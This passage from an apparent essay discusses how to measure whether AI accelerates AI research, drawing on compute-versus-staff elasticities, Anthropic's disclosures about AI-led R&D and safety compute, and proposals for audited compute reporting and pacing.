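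The last metric in the table can rise because of more compute rather than better research, since some improvements help more at larger scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. One study found that it was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at a small scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times the compute. A company that switched to transformers and then bought enough chips to use 30 times the compute would see its measured efficiency gain roughly quadruple without discovering anything new.

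Time records have the opposite weakness, since they show what people did but not what it achieved. But they may be easy to collect. In a study in METR's *Notes*, Amy Deng examined whether 5,305 transcripts of METR staff working with Claude Code could be used to set an upper limit on the time AI saves.

Spending records can partly replace an experiment, because companies should divide their budgets in proportion to each input's elasticity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore calculates the growth of total research input by averaging the growth rates of staff, experiment compute and inference compute, weighted by their shares of spending. If a company misjudges what its inputs are worth, these shares reflect its beliefs rather than the true elasticities.

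The paper found estimates for staff and experiment compute, but no data on the share of spending that goes to inference for research. This gap matters more as companies use more coding agents. The paper quotes OpenAI as reporting in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to "internal coding inference grew 100-fold" in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. If inference compute grows 100-fold while staff and experiment compute triple, total research input rises 3.1-fold when inference makes up 1% of spending and 4.3-fold when it makes up 10%.

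Such differences could decide whether AI progress can accelerate without any growth in staff or compute. In the paper's rough calibration, this happens if each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index raises research productivity by at least 15%. The paper estimates that the figure has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents, based partly on engineers' reported gains, and cites signs that it is rising. Those reports are weak evidence, and better data might well put the figure at 15% or higher.

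### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic acknowledged in its June 2026 report on AI building AI that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside AI companies. But as Tom's Hardware points out, the report did not separate AI's contribution from those of compute, data and human-led research.

In September, Anthropic published measurements of how much of its AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). According to Wheatley (2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*), AI "leads" rather than "collaborates" when it makes the more consequential decisions, such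 as which direction research should take.

The share of work that AI leads is more informative than the share of code it writes, because under the staff hypothesis, choosing a research direction is a job for people. But the 26% of work led by AI may not produce 26% of the results, since people may hand over the easier projects. We would also need to know how often AI-led and human-led projects succeed, and whether the number of AI-led successes grows when Anthropic runs more agents with the same staff.

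EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that the 6% estimate covers only the week of July 13 to 20. That week's figure shows how Anthropic divided its compute but not how output responds when the division changes, so the measurements will help answer this question only if the company repeats them. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its systems to monitor these metrics.

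Access to an AI company may not be enough to tell the two inputs apart. METR had a high level of access to Anthropic, but writes that much of the evidence the company redacted had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The details that would best explain why research sped up are therefore often the ones a company most wants to keep secret. An auditor could work around this secrecy by running the analysis inside the company and publishing only the estimated elasticities.

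Proposals for slowing AI development could also produce better data. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors verify the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log the GPU-hours of every job and details such as the type of work. Dean and Larsen believe that, with additional safeguards, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That is easily accurate enough to study the effect of doubling compute.

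However, regulators would want to sort the jobs differently from economists. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) count doubtful cases as research that makes AI more capable, so that companies can't escape a limit by relabelling their work. An economist would need a narrower category, because overcounting could bias an estimated elasticity unless the percentage overcounted stayed constant.

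An agreed slowdown would be a natural experiment. In an example from Dean and Larsen, research on more capable AI takes 66% of a company's compute without a limit and 20% with one. If the company's total compute and research staff stayed the same, the compute for this research would fall by 70%. With the three pairs of elasticities from the hiring-freeze example, output would fall to 55% of its earlier level if only compute matters, fall to 74% if both inputs matter, and stay the same if only staff matter. But the company would probably cancel its least promising experiments first, which would make compute look less important than it is. It might also move researchers to safety work, so the auditors would have to track researchers as carefully as chips.
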